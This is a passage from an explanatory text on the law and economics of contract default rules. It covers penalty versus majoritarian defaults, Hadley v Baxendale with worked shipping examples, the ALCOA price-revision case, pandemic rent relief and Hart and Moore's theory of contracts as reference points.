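Johnston's own figures suggest that few firms could have insured themselves against the pandemic as Wimbledon did. Small American businesses were losing between $255 billion and $431 billion a month, while property insurers held reserves of about $800 billion for every kind of loss, enough to cover those businesses for two or three months. After SARS, standard policies also began to exclude viral pandemics, and only about 30 to 40 percent of small and medium-sized businesses buy any business interruption insurance. Johnston acknowledges that small businesses bore most of the cost of the lockdowns, even though many landlords agreed to lower rents.

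Excusing the tenants would have moved the loss to their landlords, who had mortgages and taxes to pay and were not obviously better insured. Johnston suggests that governments should bear more of these losses because they ordered the closures, and the federal government did pay for some of the losses. That solution doesn't work when the cause is a war abroad or a steel shortage.

Schwartz and Scott's argument is about firms, and it gives little reason to apply the same default to a couple booking a wedding or a family with one restaurant. Courts could enforce contracts strictly between companies like Gap and their landlords, and more readily excuse people who make such a contract only once. They would then have to decide which parties count as sophisticated, and a chain of three restaurants with a lawyer on call could plausibly argue that it does or that it doesn't.

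## Choose between a default most parties want and one that forces disclosure

A clothing chain and a family with one restaurant may want different terms about a forced closure, but the law often has to give them the same default. The obvious choice is the majoritarian default, the term most tenants would pick. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that a court should sometimes supply a penalty default instead, to get the parties to reveal useful information to each other or to the court.

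### When the majority's term is the wrong default

Suppose that 60 of 100 shop tenants are chains that would rather pay a lower rent and bear the risk of a closure themselves. The other 40 are family businesses whose landlords could bear that risk more cheaply, so leaving it with the tenant wastes an average of $300 on each of these 40 leases. A chain's lawyers can change a clause for $50, but a family would spend $500.

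If the default is strict enforcement, the chains already have the term they want, and the families don't contract out because each would spend $500 to save $300. The total waste is $12,000. If the default is excuse, all 60 chains contract out, at a total cost of $3,000. Excuse is therefore the better default, even though only a minority wants it. Craswell makes the general point that the best single default depends on how many parties want to contract out of it and how much each would have to spend to do so.

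An excuse default would also spare courts from deciding which tenants are sophisticated, because the tenants would sort themselves. But the default works only if judges enforce the clauses the chains write, and Johnston doubts that any wording reliably excludes a broad rule of excuse.

None of these tenants is hiding anything. Ayres and Gertner were more interested in parties who deliberately withhold information to get a better price, as the buyer of the cow in Sherwood v Walker may have done.

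### Informing a court and informing the other party

Under American sales law, a court supplies a reasonable price if the parties leave it out, but usually refuses to enforce the contract if they leave out the quantity. That refusal amounts to a default quantity of zero. Few people make a contract intending to buy nothing, so this default can't be the term most parties want.

Ayres and Gertner explained the zero-quantity rule by comparing what it would cost the court and the parties to supply the missing term. A court can look up a market price, but it would have to hear a lot of evidence to work out how many tons a buyer meant to order. The parties could have written the number down at almost no cost.

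Both parties know the quantity and only the court does not, so the default should threaten both of them. Refusing to enforce the contract does this ex ante, when neither knows which way the market will move. (Ex post, it hurts only one. If the price has risen since they signed, the seller is glad to be free.)

A different default suits cases where one party knows more than the other. Ayres and Gertner discuss whether a seller's estate agent should get a share of the deposit that a house buyer forfeits by pulling out of a purchase. Estate agents deal with this question all the time, but many sellers have never thought about it. If the law gives the agent a share whenever the contract is silent, the agent has no reason to raise the subject. An agent who wants a share has to ask for it if the law gives the seller the whole deposit, and the seller then learns that the split is negotiable. Refusing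 to enforce the contract would make little sense here, because it would also punish the seller for not knowing.

People may also be wrong about the law itself. Craswell imagines a buyer who believes that a seller in breach must pay large damages, when the default is small damages and the seller knows it. The buyer won't bargain for more and may buy too little insurance. If the law set large damages as the default, either the buyer would be right or the seller would have to write a lower figure into the contract.

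Penalty defaults also have drawbacks. The court has to know which party was better informed, and that is not always clear. The parties may also forget to contract out, which leaves them with a term chosen because it is bad for one of them.

### Hadley v Baxendale

The best-known candidate for a penalty default comes from Hadley v Baxendale, an English case of 1854. The crankshaft of a steam mill in Gloucester broke, and the owners gave it to carriers to take to Greenwich, where engineers would use it as the pattern for a new one. The carriers' neglect delayed delivery by several days. The mill stood idle for those extra days, and the owners claimed the profits they had lost.

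The Court of Exchequer held that a promisee can recover losses that arise naturally from the breach and losses that both parties could reasonably have had in mind when they made the contract. It thought that most millers who sent off a broken shaft would not lose profits if it came back late, since they might, for example, have a spare. Given what the carriers knew, the owners therefore could not recover their lost profits. In *Contract Remedies*, Eric Posner (1997) classes rules like this as undercompensatory because they leave the promisee with less than she would otherwise receive.

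The case limits damages and does not excuse performance. But it also concerns what should follow from silence, because a customer who wants cover for an unusual loss has to mention it before signing.

An invented example shows how the rule can lead parties to disclose information. Suppose 100 shippers use competing carriers. A late delivery costs 80 of the shippers $100 each and costs the others $1,000 each, but the carriers can't tell them apart. Without special care, 10 percent of shipments arrive late. Special care costs $20 a shipment and cuts the late share to 2 percent. Disclosing its losses or contracting out of the default costs a shipper $18.

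| Shipper | Average cost without care | Average cost with care |
|---|---|---|
| Loses $100 from delay | $10 | $22 |
| Loses $1,000 from delay | $100 | $40 |

Care is worth buying only for the 20 high-value shippers. If the carriers could see who they were, the total cost would be $1,600.

Suppose first that the default is full liability. The average loss from a late delivery is $280, so a carrier that knows only the average expects to pay $28 a shipment if it takes no care, or $25.60 if it does, including the $20 cost of care. It therefore takes care with every shipment and charges every shipper $25.60. An ordinary shipper could spend $18 to show that it needs no care and then pay $10, but that adds up to $28, which is more than $25.60, so it doesn't. The total cost is $2,560. Economists call this pooling, because shippers with different needs get the same terms.

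Now suppose the law caps liability at $100 unless the shipper discloses a larger loss. Ordinary shippers pay $10 and say nothing. A high-value shipper who said nothing would pay $10 and bear another $90 of expected loss herself. She discloses instead, because care and full cover cost her $40, plus $18 for the disclosure. Disclosure thus separates high-value shippers from ordinary ones, and the total cost is 80 × $10 plus 20 × $58, or $1,960. Compared with full liability, the cap saves $960 of needless care but adds $360 in disclosure costs.

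### When the cap does worse

In 1991 Lucian Bebchuk and Steven Shavell compared the two liability rules in a formal model. They too found that which rule is better depends on how many buyers have unusually large losses. With the same costs as before, the totals change as follows.

| High-value shippers out of 100 | Full liability | Liability capped at $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $2,560 | $1,960 |
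| 35 | $3,220 | $2,680 |
| 50 | $3,400 | $3,400 |
| 80 | $3,760 | $4,840 |

When 80 of the shippers have large losses, the cap makes all 80 spend $18, whereas under full liability only the 20 ordinary shippers have to contract out. Everyone gets the right amount of care under both defaults, so the better default is the one that fewer shippers have to contract out of.

Disclosure can also be wasteful. With 35 high-value shippers, the shared price under full liability is $28.30, so the ordinary shippers opt out and pay $28 instead. Each spends $18 on opting out to avoid $12 of needless care, because leaving also frees them from helping to pay for the high-value shippers. The total cost is $390 higher than if everyone had stayed. The same thing happens in the original example if opting out costs slightly less. At $15 instead of $18, the 80 ordinary shippers leave and the total under full liability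 rises from $2,560 to $2,800.

In all of these cases, a court that chose the term most shippers want would have picked a default at least as good as the other one. The cap does better when most shippers are ordinary, and full liability does better when most are not. So the example shows how a default can reveal information, but it doesn't yet show that the majority's term is ever the worse default.

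That changes if disclosure raises the shipper's bill. Jason Johnston pointed out in 1990 that a shipper who admits to having $1,000 at stake also reveals how much she would pay. A carrier with little competition can then charge her more. Disclosure saves her $42 in the original example, so she will keep quiet if she expects the carrier to add more than that. If all 20 keep quiet, nobody gets care, and the total cost is $2,800 under the cap, compared with $2,560 under full liability. The cap is then the wrong default, even though 80 of the 100 shippers would still choose it. Competition among carriers weakens this objection, since a rival can offer the shipper care at cost.

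The party who receives the information must also be able to use it. Craswell notes that a mass business may be unable to adjust its service for individual customers. If the carriers put every parcel on the same wagons and must choose a single level of care, the best they can achieve is $2,560. Full liability already gives them a reason to choose that level. Under the cap, any money the shippers spend on disclosure is added to that amount.

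### Losses that depend on chance

*The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale* (Adler 1999) disputes another assumption of the standard account, that each shipper's loss from a breach is certain. Because the loss depends partly on chance, a party who expects large losses may have a reason not to disclose this, even under a penalty default.

Suppose an ordinary shipper loses $100 in one late delivery out of ten and nothing in the rest, while a high-value shipper loses $500 in every late delivery. If damages are capped at $100 and the carrier takes no care to avoid delays, the ordinary shipper costs the carrier an average of $1 and the high-value shipper costs it $10. If no shipper discloses its type, the carrier charges each of them the average across all shippers, $2.80.

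A silent high-value shipper therefore pays $2.80 and bears another $40 of expected loss, a total of $42.80. Disclosing would cost her $48, made up of $20 for care, $10 for the remaining risk and $18 for the disclosure. She stays silent because she then gets $10 worth of cover for $2.80, even though disclosure would have lowered the combined cost by $2.

The effect is limited. A shipper with $1,000 at stake would still disclose, because the subsidy on the first $100 is too small to make up for what she would lose by staying silent. In *Hadley Reprise*, a later reply to critics, Adler agreed that penalty defaults can separate the parties efficiently, perhaps often. He claimed only that they do so in fewer situations than people had thought, and that the right default is harder to identify.

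Oren Bar-Gill's *Quantifying Foreseeability* (*Florida State University Law Review*, Volume 33, Number 3, 2006) drops the assumption that buyers' losses come in two sizes. It models competing sellers and a continuous range of losses. When communication costs little, the best cap on damages is well above the average buyer's loss. A court that follows Hadley and asks what ordinary customers lose could therefore set the cap too low. The best cap also rises as buyers become more alike and falls as sellers get better at performing.

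### The dispute over whether courts use penalty defaults

Eric Posner argued in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*, written for the same symposium, that the penalty default is "a theoretical curiosity that has no existence in contract doctrine." Ayres replied to him in *Ya-Huh: There Are and Should Be Penalty Defaults*, and also to the economist Eric Maskin, who had asked whether such rules have any theoretical rationale.

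The reasoning in Hadley gives Posner some support. The judges considered what usually happens to millers, which is how a court looks for a majoritarian default, and did not mention making customers disclose anything. In the shipping example, 80 of the 100 shippers want the cap, but it also makes the other 20 speak up. Because one rule can both suit the majority and force disclosure, people who agree about its effects may still classify it differently.

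The zero-quantity rule is harder for Posner to explain. Courts enforce a contract that leaves out the price but not one that leaves out the quantity, and the reason seems to be more that courts can easily find out a reasonable price but not the quantity the parties wanted. Price is also an essential term, so if courts were only declining to invent a deal for parties who hadn't finished making one, they would have the same reason to refuse when the price is missing.

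How much this matters depends on the purpose of the theory. In an earlier exchange with Posner, Ayres said that modern economic scholars of contract were not trying to predict the details of existing law. If their aim is to advise courts, a penalty default could be a good idea even though no court has adopted one.

Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, concludes that contra proferentem is a penalty default, which means at least one exists. Under this rule, courts read an ambiguous contract against the party who drafted it. They apply it constantly to insurance policies, and many say openly that they want to punish vague drafting so that the insurer will write a clearer clause.

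Boardman also thinks the rule is a bad one. A clearer clause does not help a policyholder who doesn't read or can't understand it. The insurer has little reason to redraft if its competitors face the same penalty and all can pass the cost on through premiums. The rule sometimes even widens the misunderstanding between insurer and customer. She expects similar trouble wherever courts apply penalty defaults to standard consumer contracts.

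The estate agent example also has this serious problem. An agent can satisfy the law by adding a sentence about deposits to page six of a printed form, but the seller may sign without noticing it and so remain uninformed. Penalty defaults should work best when the party who needs the information will read the contract and can act on it, as a carrier or a uranium buyer probably would.

### Tailored defaults

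A court could try to avoid the choice by giving each pair of parties the term that suits them. Craswell explains that detailed rules for doing this are expensive to write and nobody can list every case in advance, so the law usually ends up with a vague standard for judges to apply later. His example is an excuse for performance that is no longer commercially "reasonable". He says vague standards lead to more litigation and mistakes, and make the result harder for the parties to predict.

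Tailoring can also remove the reason to disclose. In the shipping example, full liability is a perfectly tailored remedy because each shipper recovers exactly what she lost. The 20 high-value shippers therefore have no need to identify themselves beforehand, and the carrier takes the same care of everyone's goods. Under the cap, those 20 do identify themselves, because it would not cover their losses.

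A similar problem arises when a court decides case by case which party was better informed and holds the contract's silence against that party. This may be fairer than a fixed rule against, say, all estate agents. But an estate agent who can't tell before signing whether the court will consider him the better-informed party has less reason to speak. If the rule is meant to change what people say when they contract, they need to know in advance that silence will count against them.

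### Filling the gap in favour of the stronger party

In *'Agreeing to Disagree'* (2004), Omri Ben-Shahar argues that both kinds of default can be wrong for terms the parties left open because they could not agree. He imagines a landlord and tenant who settle everything except the rent, when a reasonable rent would be anywhere from $3,000 to $5,000 a month. A majoritarian default might set it at $4,000, while a penalty default would set it at $3,000 if the landlord drafted the lease.

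Ben-Shahar would let each side enforce the lease, but only on the terms best for the other side. The tenant can enforce it if she pays $5,000, and the landlord can enforce it if he accepts $3,000. Neither can complain that the court imposed a compromise they meant to reject.

Ben-Shahar's approach could help with clauses that postpone the question of excuse. Suppose a lease says the parties will agree on a fair reduced rent if the government closes the premises, and the talks then fail. The tenant could keep the lease by paying the highest reasonable reduced rent, and the landlord could hold the tenant to the lease by accepting the lowest. Each would still have something to gain from an agreement, and neither could get out of the lease just by refusing to negotiate.

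In his later bargaining-power theory, Ben-Shahar says courts should fill in a missing price in favour of the stronger bargainer. He compares this to a parent who tells a child to mow the lawn without saying whether that includes the back yard. The parent could have dictated either version, so the child should do what the parent meant. He also argues that a default favouring the weaker side would achieve little between parties who bargain, because the stronger side would contract out of it.

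For excuse, Ben-Shahar's theory is most relevant when neither party is clearly better placed to bear the risk. A court could then release whichever side had the stronger bargaining position. But in most of these cases the parties have agreed on a price, and a strong buyer may already have used her position to push it down. A court that also filled the gap in her favor might be counting the same advantage twice. The theory is more convincing when the contract leaves out the price.

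### Parties who keep whatever default they get

All these arguments assume that people who dislike a default will contract out of it if the benefit exceeds the cost. Korobkin (1998) tested this with law students, who advised clients in imaginary contract negotiations. He gave different groups different legal defaults, such as limited or full liability. *Default Pull* reports that the default affected which terms the students preferred. The result fits loss aversion, the tendency to mind giving something up more than one would value gaining it. Korobkin's *Inertia and Preference in Contract Negotiation* covers the same bias towards the terms in standard forms.

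Results from students with imaginary clients are weak evidence of what a shipping firm would do with its own money. If the effect is real, though, it is also a problem for majoritarian defaults, because a court that wants to supply the term most parties would choose has to assume that their choice doesn't depend on the existing default. The same problem affects evidence from existing contracts, such as the many in Benoliel's study that kept the legal default on impossibility.

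A penalty default is riskier, because people who fail to opt out are left with a term they were never meant to keep. But it can still work when many of them fail to opt out. In the shipping example, if none of the 20 high-value shippers discloses, the cap costs $240 more in total than full liability. Each disclosure lowers the total cost under the cap by $42, so the cap is cheaper than full liability if at least 6 of them disclose.

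Parties may also keep a default because proposing an unusual term can make the other side suspicious, as Omri Ben-Shahar and John Pottow argued in another article from the 2006 symposium. A builder who asks to be excused if the ground turns out to be unstable may only be copying a clause from an earlier job, but the customer will wonder what the builder knows about the ground. A penalty default is meant to prompt this inference, so a builder with nothing to hide may accept a term that suits him badly.

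Some defaults have the opposite problem and don't stick. In *Rethinking Nudge*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021) argue that learning enough to make a sensible choice is often a bigger obstacle than the effort of opting out. People who find that learning too hard may give up a default without understanding what it does for them. Willis describes how banks got round a default meant to protect their customers. American rules barred banks from charging overdraft fees on cash-machine withdrawals and everyday card payments unless the customer agreed, so the banks set about getting customers to agree. Such defaults are most likely to fail when a firm strongly opposes them and has easy access to consumers who find the choice confusing.

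An opt-out from contractual excuse is therefore good evidence of what a party wanted only if that party understood what it was giving up. A chain that deletes the excuse from its lease in return for a lower rent has probably thought about the risk. A family restaurant that signs a landlord's form with the same deletion in small print may not know that the law would otherwise have released it.

### Events that neither party considers

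Ayres and Gertner accept in a footnote that no default can prompt people to deal with an event they never consider. For such events they refer the reader to Posner and Rosenfield.

This limit matters much more for excuse than for late deliveries. A miller knows before he signs that his mill has stopped, but a court asked to excuse a promisor has to find out whether either party knew anything comparable. Westinghouse knew how little uranium it had bought to cover its promises, and its customers may not have known. A strict default would have given Westinghouse a reason to ask for an exception, and the request would have warned its customers. In Taylor v Caldwell, neither side had anything to disclose about the fire.

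The line between the two kinds of event is not fixed. A promisor who expects the default not to excuse it can ask for a clause that excuses it for any event beyond its control, even if it has no particular one in mind. The clause settles who bears the loss, but the promisee learns almost nothing from it about how likely a loss is, so she can't plan for it much better than before. A harsh default may also lead a party to investigate its risks before signing, and it will then foresee some events that would otherwise have surprised it. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar note that defaults differ in how strongly they encourage people to gather the information they need for an informed choice.

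An event also surprises people in this way only once. When the Suez Canal closed in 1956, a shipowner could argue that nobody had planned for it. By the time it closed again in 1967, American courts had refused to make customers pay for the detour. A shipowner who still quoted a flat rate with no clause about the canal had chosen to say nothing, and a default that left him with the cost of the detour could have some effect on the next contract.

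## Decide whether a court should split the loss

Strict enforcement leaves an unforeseen loss with the promisor, and excuse leaves most of it with the promisee. A court could instead keep the contract in force and change its terms so that each side bears part of the loss. American courts almost never do this. The best-known exception is *Aluminum Co. of America v. Essex Group, Inc* (Teitelbaum, 1980), which set a new price for smelting aluminium in a contract that could run until 1988.

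### The ALCOA price formula

In 1967 the Aluminum Company of America (ALCOA) agreed to turn alumina, the raw material, into aluminium for Essex, a maker of wire and cable. The starting price was 15 cents a pound. Of this, 4 cents was fixed, 5 cents followed an index of construction costs, and 3 cents followed ALCOA's wages at the plant. The remaining 3 cents followed a government index of wholesale prices, which both companies expected to keep pace with ALCOA's other production costs. The contract also capped the price at 65 percent of a published price for aluminium.

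ALCOA designed the formula with help from the economist Alan Greenspan, and both sides checked how the indices had moved in the past. ALCOA hoped to earn about 4 cents a pound. But from 1973, OPEC's oil price rises and new pollution controls pushed up the cost of electricity, which smelting uses in huge amounts.

| Year | Wholesale index (1967 = 100) | Non-labour cost per pound | ALCOA's result per pound |
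|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 102.5 | 4.4 cents | 5.8 cents profit |
| 1973 | 125.9 | 5.8 cents | 4.5 cents profit |
| 1975 | 171.5 | 11.5 cents | 0.2 cents profit |
| 1978 | 209.4 | 22.7 cents | 10.5 cents loss |

By 1978 the part of the price tied to this index had risen only from 3 cents to about 6.3 cents. When the case came to trial, ALCOA had still made about $9 million overall on the contract, but it stood to lose more than $75 million over the remaining term. Meanwhile, Essex was reselling some of the metal. In June 1979, aluminium that had cost it about 36 cents a pound sold for about 73 cents.

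The companies had tried to settle the matter themselves. Their heads met in July 1975, and ALCOA later claimed that Essex had agreed at the meeting to pay ALCOA's actual costs. Teitelbaum found that ALCOA had not proved this, partly because Essex had been under no pressure to agree. Essex did pay a temporary surcharge of no more than 2 cents a pound from 1976 to 1978.

At trial, Essex argued that ALCOA had accepted the risk, since the contract had a ceiling on the price but no floor. In an earlier case, Publicker v Union Carbide, a court had read a price ceiling this way and refused to help a seller whose costs had risen to 37.2 cents a gallon against a price of 26.5 cents. Judge Teitelbaum replied that the Publicker contract dated from 1972, after OPEC had already raised prices sharply, whereas ALCOA had signed in 1967. He thought both companies had expected ALCOA's profit to stay between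 1 and 7 cents a pound, and that ALCOA had accepted the risk only within that range. The contract did not mention this range, but he inferred it from the care the companies had taken in choosing the index.

### The substituted price

Cancelling the contract would have helped ALCOA too much, because it could have sold its aluminium at the high market price while Essex lost the long-term supply it had bargained for. Teitelbaum therefore ordered Essex to pay the higher of the original formula price and a price that gave ALCOA a profit of 1 cent a pound, up to the contract's ceiling.

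The table shows how this works with invented figures. The formula gives 30 cents and the ceiling is 40 cents.

| ALCOA's cost | Its result under the original contract | New price | Its result under the new price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | 5 cents profit | 30 cents | 5 cents profit |
| 35 cents | 5 cents loss | 36 cents | 1 cent profit |
| 45 cents | 15 cents loss | 40 cents | 5 cents loss |

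This splits the loss unequally. ALCOA absorbs a rise in costs until its profit falls to 1 cent, Essex pays for any further rise up to the ceiling, and ALCOA pays for everything above that. An insurance policy with a deductible and an upper limit divides losses in a similar way. Teitelbaum understood that ALCOA would still lose money at the ceiling, though less than before.

The middle layer weakens ALCOA's reason to control its costs. At a cost of 35 cents, saving a cent on electricity lowers the price by a cent and leaves ALCOA no better off. Once the price reaches the ceiling, ALCOA keeps whatever it saves, so the weaker incentive would have become a serious problem only if energy costs had fallen.

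### The later standing of the ruling

Courts did not follow the decision. Halpern (1987), in *Application of the Doctrine of Commercial Impracticability*, found that it had "virtually faded into obscurity" within seven years and that the most recent cases ignored it, including Posner's opinion in the Carbon County case. The legal scholar John Dawson called the ruling "a lonely monument on a bleak landscape", although some other writers had welcomed it as a new spirit in contract law.

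Halpern thought the judge might have had more influence if he had only widened the grounds for excuse. Rewriting the price was much more radical, because it treated the contract as a relationship that the parties had a duty to keep fair. Some scholars compare long-term contracts to partnerships, but lawyers had not agreed on that view, so the remedy had no accepted basis.

No higher court ruled on the new price because the companies settled shortly before the appeal hearing, as the appeals court had urged. Halpern cites the legal sociologist Stewart Macaulay, who saw the ruling and the uncertain appeal as a kind of "coercive mediation" that changed the companies' bargaining power without imposing a final result. Essex had offered only a small surcharge when it thought its contract was secure.

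Camero doubted in 2015 that loss sharing would improve the law much, because it leaves the vague wording of the impracticability doctrine unchanged.

### When sharing reduces the loss

In 1985 Leon Trakman, who favoured sharing losses, saw the ALCOA decision as the start of a move away from all-or-nothing remedies. A practical argument for splitting a loss is that both sides can often reduce it.

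Suppose a lockdown will cost a restaurant and its landlord $100,000 between them. The restaurant can cut this loss by $30,000 if it spends $10,000 on a takeaway counter, and the landlord can cut it by another $30,000 if it spends $10,000 to open a courtyard for outdoor tables. If the restaurant bears the whole loss, it builds the counter, but the landlord has no reason to open the courtyard unless the restaurant pays for it. If they share the loss equally, each saves $15,000 by spending $10,000, so both go ahead.

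But sharing halves each side's incentive to reduce the loss. If each step saved only $15,000, the party taking it would gain $7,500, so neither would spend the $10,000. A party who bore the whole loss would still take its own step. An equal split works well when both sides have cheap ways to reduce the loss, and badly when only one does or when the savings are modest.

Posner and Rosenfield rejected sharing partly because of these weaker incentives. They also thought sharing would move risk away from the superior risk bearer and cost too much to administer. Givati and colleagues point out that Posner and Rosenfield considered sharing only the money the parties had already spent, not the profits the parties had expected.

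Splitting a loss can waste money on insurance, as the pump example shows. Without the raised platform, the buyer could insure against a stoppage for $2,400, while the seller would have to pay $3,000 for cover and $1,500 for an appraisal. If each had to bear half the loss, the buyer would pay $1,200 for cover, and the seller would pay $1,500 for cover plus the full $1,500 for the appraisal. The total would be $4,200, which is $1,800 more than if the buyer carried the whole risk.

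### What a court must know to reprice a deal

A court that splits the loss has to work out a new price, while one that enforces or cancels the contract does not. White's proposal for flexible damages has the same difficulty. Teitelbaum conceded that the companies' managers could run their businesses better than he could, but he thought hindsight gave him far better information than they had in 1967. He knew what had happened to energy costs, but he could not learn from hindsight what ALCOA would have charged in 1967 to accept the risk of an oil shock, or what Essex would have paid to avoid sharing it.

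Even current costs can be hard to establish. Gulf Oil asked a Florida court to release it from a contract to supply jet fuel to Eastern Air Lines. The court couldn't tell whether Gulf was making or losing money on the fuel, because Gulf's cost figures included profits that one part of the company had earned from another.

Courts can reprice a contract much more easily when it already implies a rate. In an Indiana case that Teitelbaum relied on, a buyer agreed to pay $15,000 for land that both sides thought was 133 acres. After a survey found only about 105 acres, the parties cut the price to $12,000. The land was actually 129 acres, and the court made the buyer pay for the difference. The court needed only the acreage and the price per acre to calculate the amount, whereas the ALCOA contract had no agreed price for the risk of an oil shock.

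Some foreign courts, according to an appendix to the ALCOA opinion, end the contract unless the party who benefits from the change offers fair new terms. The court then avoids setting a price directly, but the party hurt by the change can gain too much bargaining power. Essex stood to lose a margin of about 37 cents a pound if its contract ended, so it might have agreed to a price increase far larger than the 10 or 11 cents a pound ALCOA was losing. The court would still have to decide which offers were fair.

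### A shock that hits everyone

Givati and colleagues argue that the case for putting the whole loss on one party is weakest when a shock hits the entire economy. Neither a shop nor its landlord could have prevented the pandemic, and insurers usually exclude such risks. A large landlord may even be less able than the shop to bear the risk, since all its tenants stop paying at once. American property companies owe about $3.50 for every dollar of their own capital, so a long run of unpaid rent can ruin them too.

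They argue that vague law helps here. If neither side can predict the ruling, both have reason to settle and share the loss, and no judge has to calculate the split. They illustrate this with a court that decides by tossing a coin.

Suppose a tenant owes $100,000 in rent but has only $60,000. The landlord has $50,000 and owes its bank $70,000. Going bankrupt would cost either of them another $40,000 in fees, disruption and missed opportunities.

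If the court is certain to enforce the lease, the landlord will insist on the whole $60,000 and the tenant will go bankrupt. If it is certain to excuse the tenant, the landlord will get nothing and go bankrupt instead. Either bankruptcy wastes $40,000.

If the court tosses a coin, the landlord is equally likely to collect $60,000 or lose $40,000 through bankruptcy, so it gains $10,000 on average by going to court. The tenant has an even chance of losing both its $60,000 and the $40,000, for an average loss of $50,000. The landlord needs at least $20,000 to repay its bank, so any settlement between $20,000 and $50,000 leaves both solvent and better off than a trial would.

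The settlement also adjusts to what the tenant can afford. A tenant with only $30,000 would settle for something between $20,000 and $30,000. A fixed rule that tenants pay half the rent, here $50,000, would bankrupt this tenant. This is partly why Givati and colleagues prefer uncertainty to an equal split.

The mechanism fails if both sides are too confident. In this example, they can settle only if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 140 percent. If each puts its chance at 80 percent, the landlord will demand at least $40,000 and the tenant will offer no more than $20,000.

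The result also assumes that the landlord collects everything a bankrupt tenant owns. In practice, other creditors would take a share. If the landlord were certain to win in court but expected to recover only $35,000 from the bankruptcy, it would still gain by accepting $40,000 now, and the tenant would keep $20,000.

### Rent relief in the pandemic

Givati and colleagues think something like this happened in 2020. They cite the 39 percent fall in state contract cases and the rent reductions that nearly half of surveyed retailers received. Civil cases overall also fell that year, but by less.

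Johnston objects that the law was never very uncertain. In his survey of pandemic cases, courts almost never granted a default excuse. He agrees that parties renegotiate after a shock, but he expects the side that would lose from performance to offer something in return for the change. For example, a tenant might agree to a longer lease in exchange for three months' rent off.

In the coin-flip example, if the chance of excuse is 2 percent instead of 50, the landlord will accept no less than $58,000 of the tenant's $60,000. Settling may save the tenant from bankruptcy, but it hardly splits the loss.

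Yet his survey counts what courts eventually decided, and the parties had to bargain before they knew how courts would rule. Early in 2021, a Massachusetts court released Caffé Nero from rent for the period when the state banned customers from eating or drinking on the premises. Weeks later, a New York court refused to release Gap under a similar clause. In the spring of 2020, a Boston landlord could reasonably have worried about losing in court, while a New York landlord could rely on decades of strict decisions and had much less reason to compromise for fear of losing.

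The figures fit the theory of Givati and colleagues but are weak evidence for it. A landlord with no prospect of finding a new tenant had good reason to accept less rent whatever the law was, and government aid helped some tenants pay part of what they owed. Givati and colleagues accept that parties would have renegotiated many contracts anyway. They argue that uncertainty about excuse led to a better division of the losses, but the survey result they cite shows only how many retailers got relief, not how the parties divided the loss or whether the law influenced them.

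They nevertheless advise lawmakers to leave the law on excuse vague. Courts would struggle to keep it vague during a long crisis, because each ruling makes the next one easier to predict. Before anyone follows the advice, researchers could compare shops in the same city whose leases clearly ruled out excuse with shops whose leases were vague. If both groups received about the same rent relief, legal uncertainty probably did little to produce it.

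## Judge whether the parties will regard revised terms as fair

A landlord and a tenant who agree on a lower rent still have to deal with each other for the rest of the lease, as ALCOA and Essex did after Essex agreed to pay a surcharge. If one side thinks the new terms are unfair, it may stay in the contract but do its part badly, and none of the calculations so far includes that loss.

In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Hart and Moore (2008) distinguish performance within the letter of a contract, which a court can enforce, from performance within its spirit, which it can't. A judge can tell whether a caterer brought food to a wedding, but not whether the cake was as good as it should have been. Customers can be difficult too, for instance by paying late or quibbling over details. Hart and Moore call it "shading" when a party who feels unfairly treated retaliates in these ways.

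"Contracts as Reference Points" (Hart and Moore, 2008) assumes that doing a job well costs about the same as doing it badly, so people do it well unless they feel badly treated. People feel badly treated when they get less than they think they are entitled to. Nobody feels entitled to more than the best outcome the contract permits, but if it permits several outcomes, each side feels entitled to the one it likes best.

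### What a grievance costs

Hart and Moore measure a party's grievance in money, as the gap between the best outcome the contract permits and what the party got. The harm that party does to the other side for each dollar of grievance is θ, which lies between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.2, a seller who gets $50 less than she felt entitled to will shade enough to cost the buyer $10.

Their simplest example is a good that is worth $100 to the buyer and costs the seller nothing to make. Suppose the parties have left the price open and now settle on a price p. The buyer felt entitled to pay nothing, so he has a grievance of p and costs the seller θp. The seller felt entitled to $100, so she has a grievance of 100 − p and costs the buyer θ(100 − p). The total loss is:

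θp + θ(100 − p) = 100θ

The price they agree on doesn't change the total loss from shading. With θ at 0.2, the parties lose $20 whether they settle on $10 or $90, because a higher price reduces the seller's grievance and increases the buyer's by the same amount. They can't avoid the loss by paying each other not to shade, since no court could enforce the promise.

The parties can avoid the loss by fixing the price before they depend on each other. Six months before a wedding, many caterers are competing for the work, so both sides can accept the going rate as fair. A week before, neither side has an alternative, and each can easily believe it deserves most of the gain from the deal.

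But a fixed price causes trouble when costs or values change. In another of Hart and Moore's examples, either side may refuse to trade, and three situations are possible.

| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Price fixed at $9 | Price fixed at $10 | Any price from $9 to $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | $0 | Trade | No trade | Trade |
| $20 | $10 | No trade | Trade | Trade |
| $20 | $0 | Trade | Trade | Trade, with a grievance of $1 |

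The price range lets the parties trade in every situation. They can argue over the price only in the third, where both would accept either $9 or $10. Compared with a fixed price of $9, the range gains $10 in the second situation and loses θ dollars to grievance in the third. If θ is 0.5 and the third situation has an 80 percent chance, the average loss from grievance is 40 cents, so the range is worth having if the second situation has more than a 4 percent chance.

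If the contract allowed any price from $0 to $20, the parties would still trade in every situation, but the grievance in the last row would be $20 instead of $1. The theory therefore implies that a contract should leave some room to adjust the price, but no more than the parties need to keep trading.

In this model either party can walk away without paying damages, which a promisor in an ordinary contract can't do. Hart and Moore are confident that the main ideas also apply to contracts that a court will enforce, but they didn't work out the details.

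Hart and Moore also accept that people compare their own terms with other people's. An employee may be content with her wage until the firm hires someone no better at a higher wage. They suggest that a seller feels underpaid if everyone else in the market is getting more than the contract allows, and that a buyer feels overcharged if everyone else is paying less. A fixed price can therefore cause resentment if it lasts long enough for the market to move away from it. It makes sense to fix the price of catering six months ahead, but perhaps not five years ahead. ALCOA probably felt this sort of grievance, since it was losing money on metal that Essex could resell for about twice what Essex had paid.

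### Rigid and flexible contracts in the laboratory

In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) tested the theory on students in Zurich, who played buyers and sellers for 15 rounds and were regrouped at random each round. The seller's cost of making the product was 20 points with a probability of 80 percent and 80 points otherwise, and nobody knew which until after they had signed. The product was worth 140 points to the buyer at normal quality and 100 at low quality. Low quality cost the seller 5 points more, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it.

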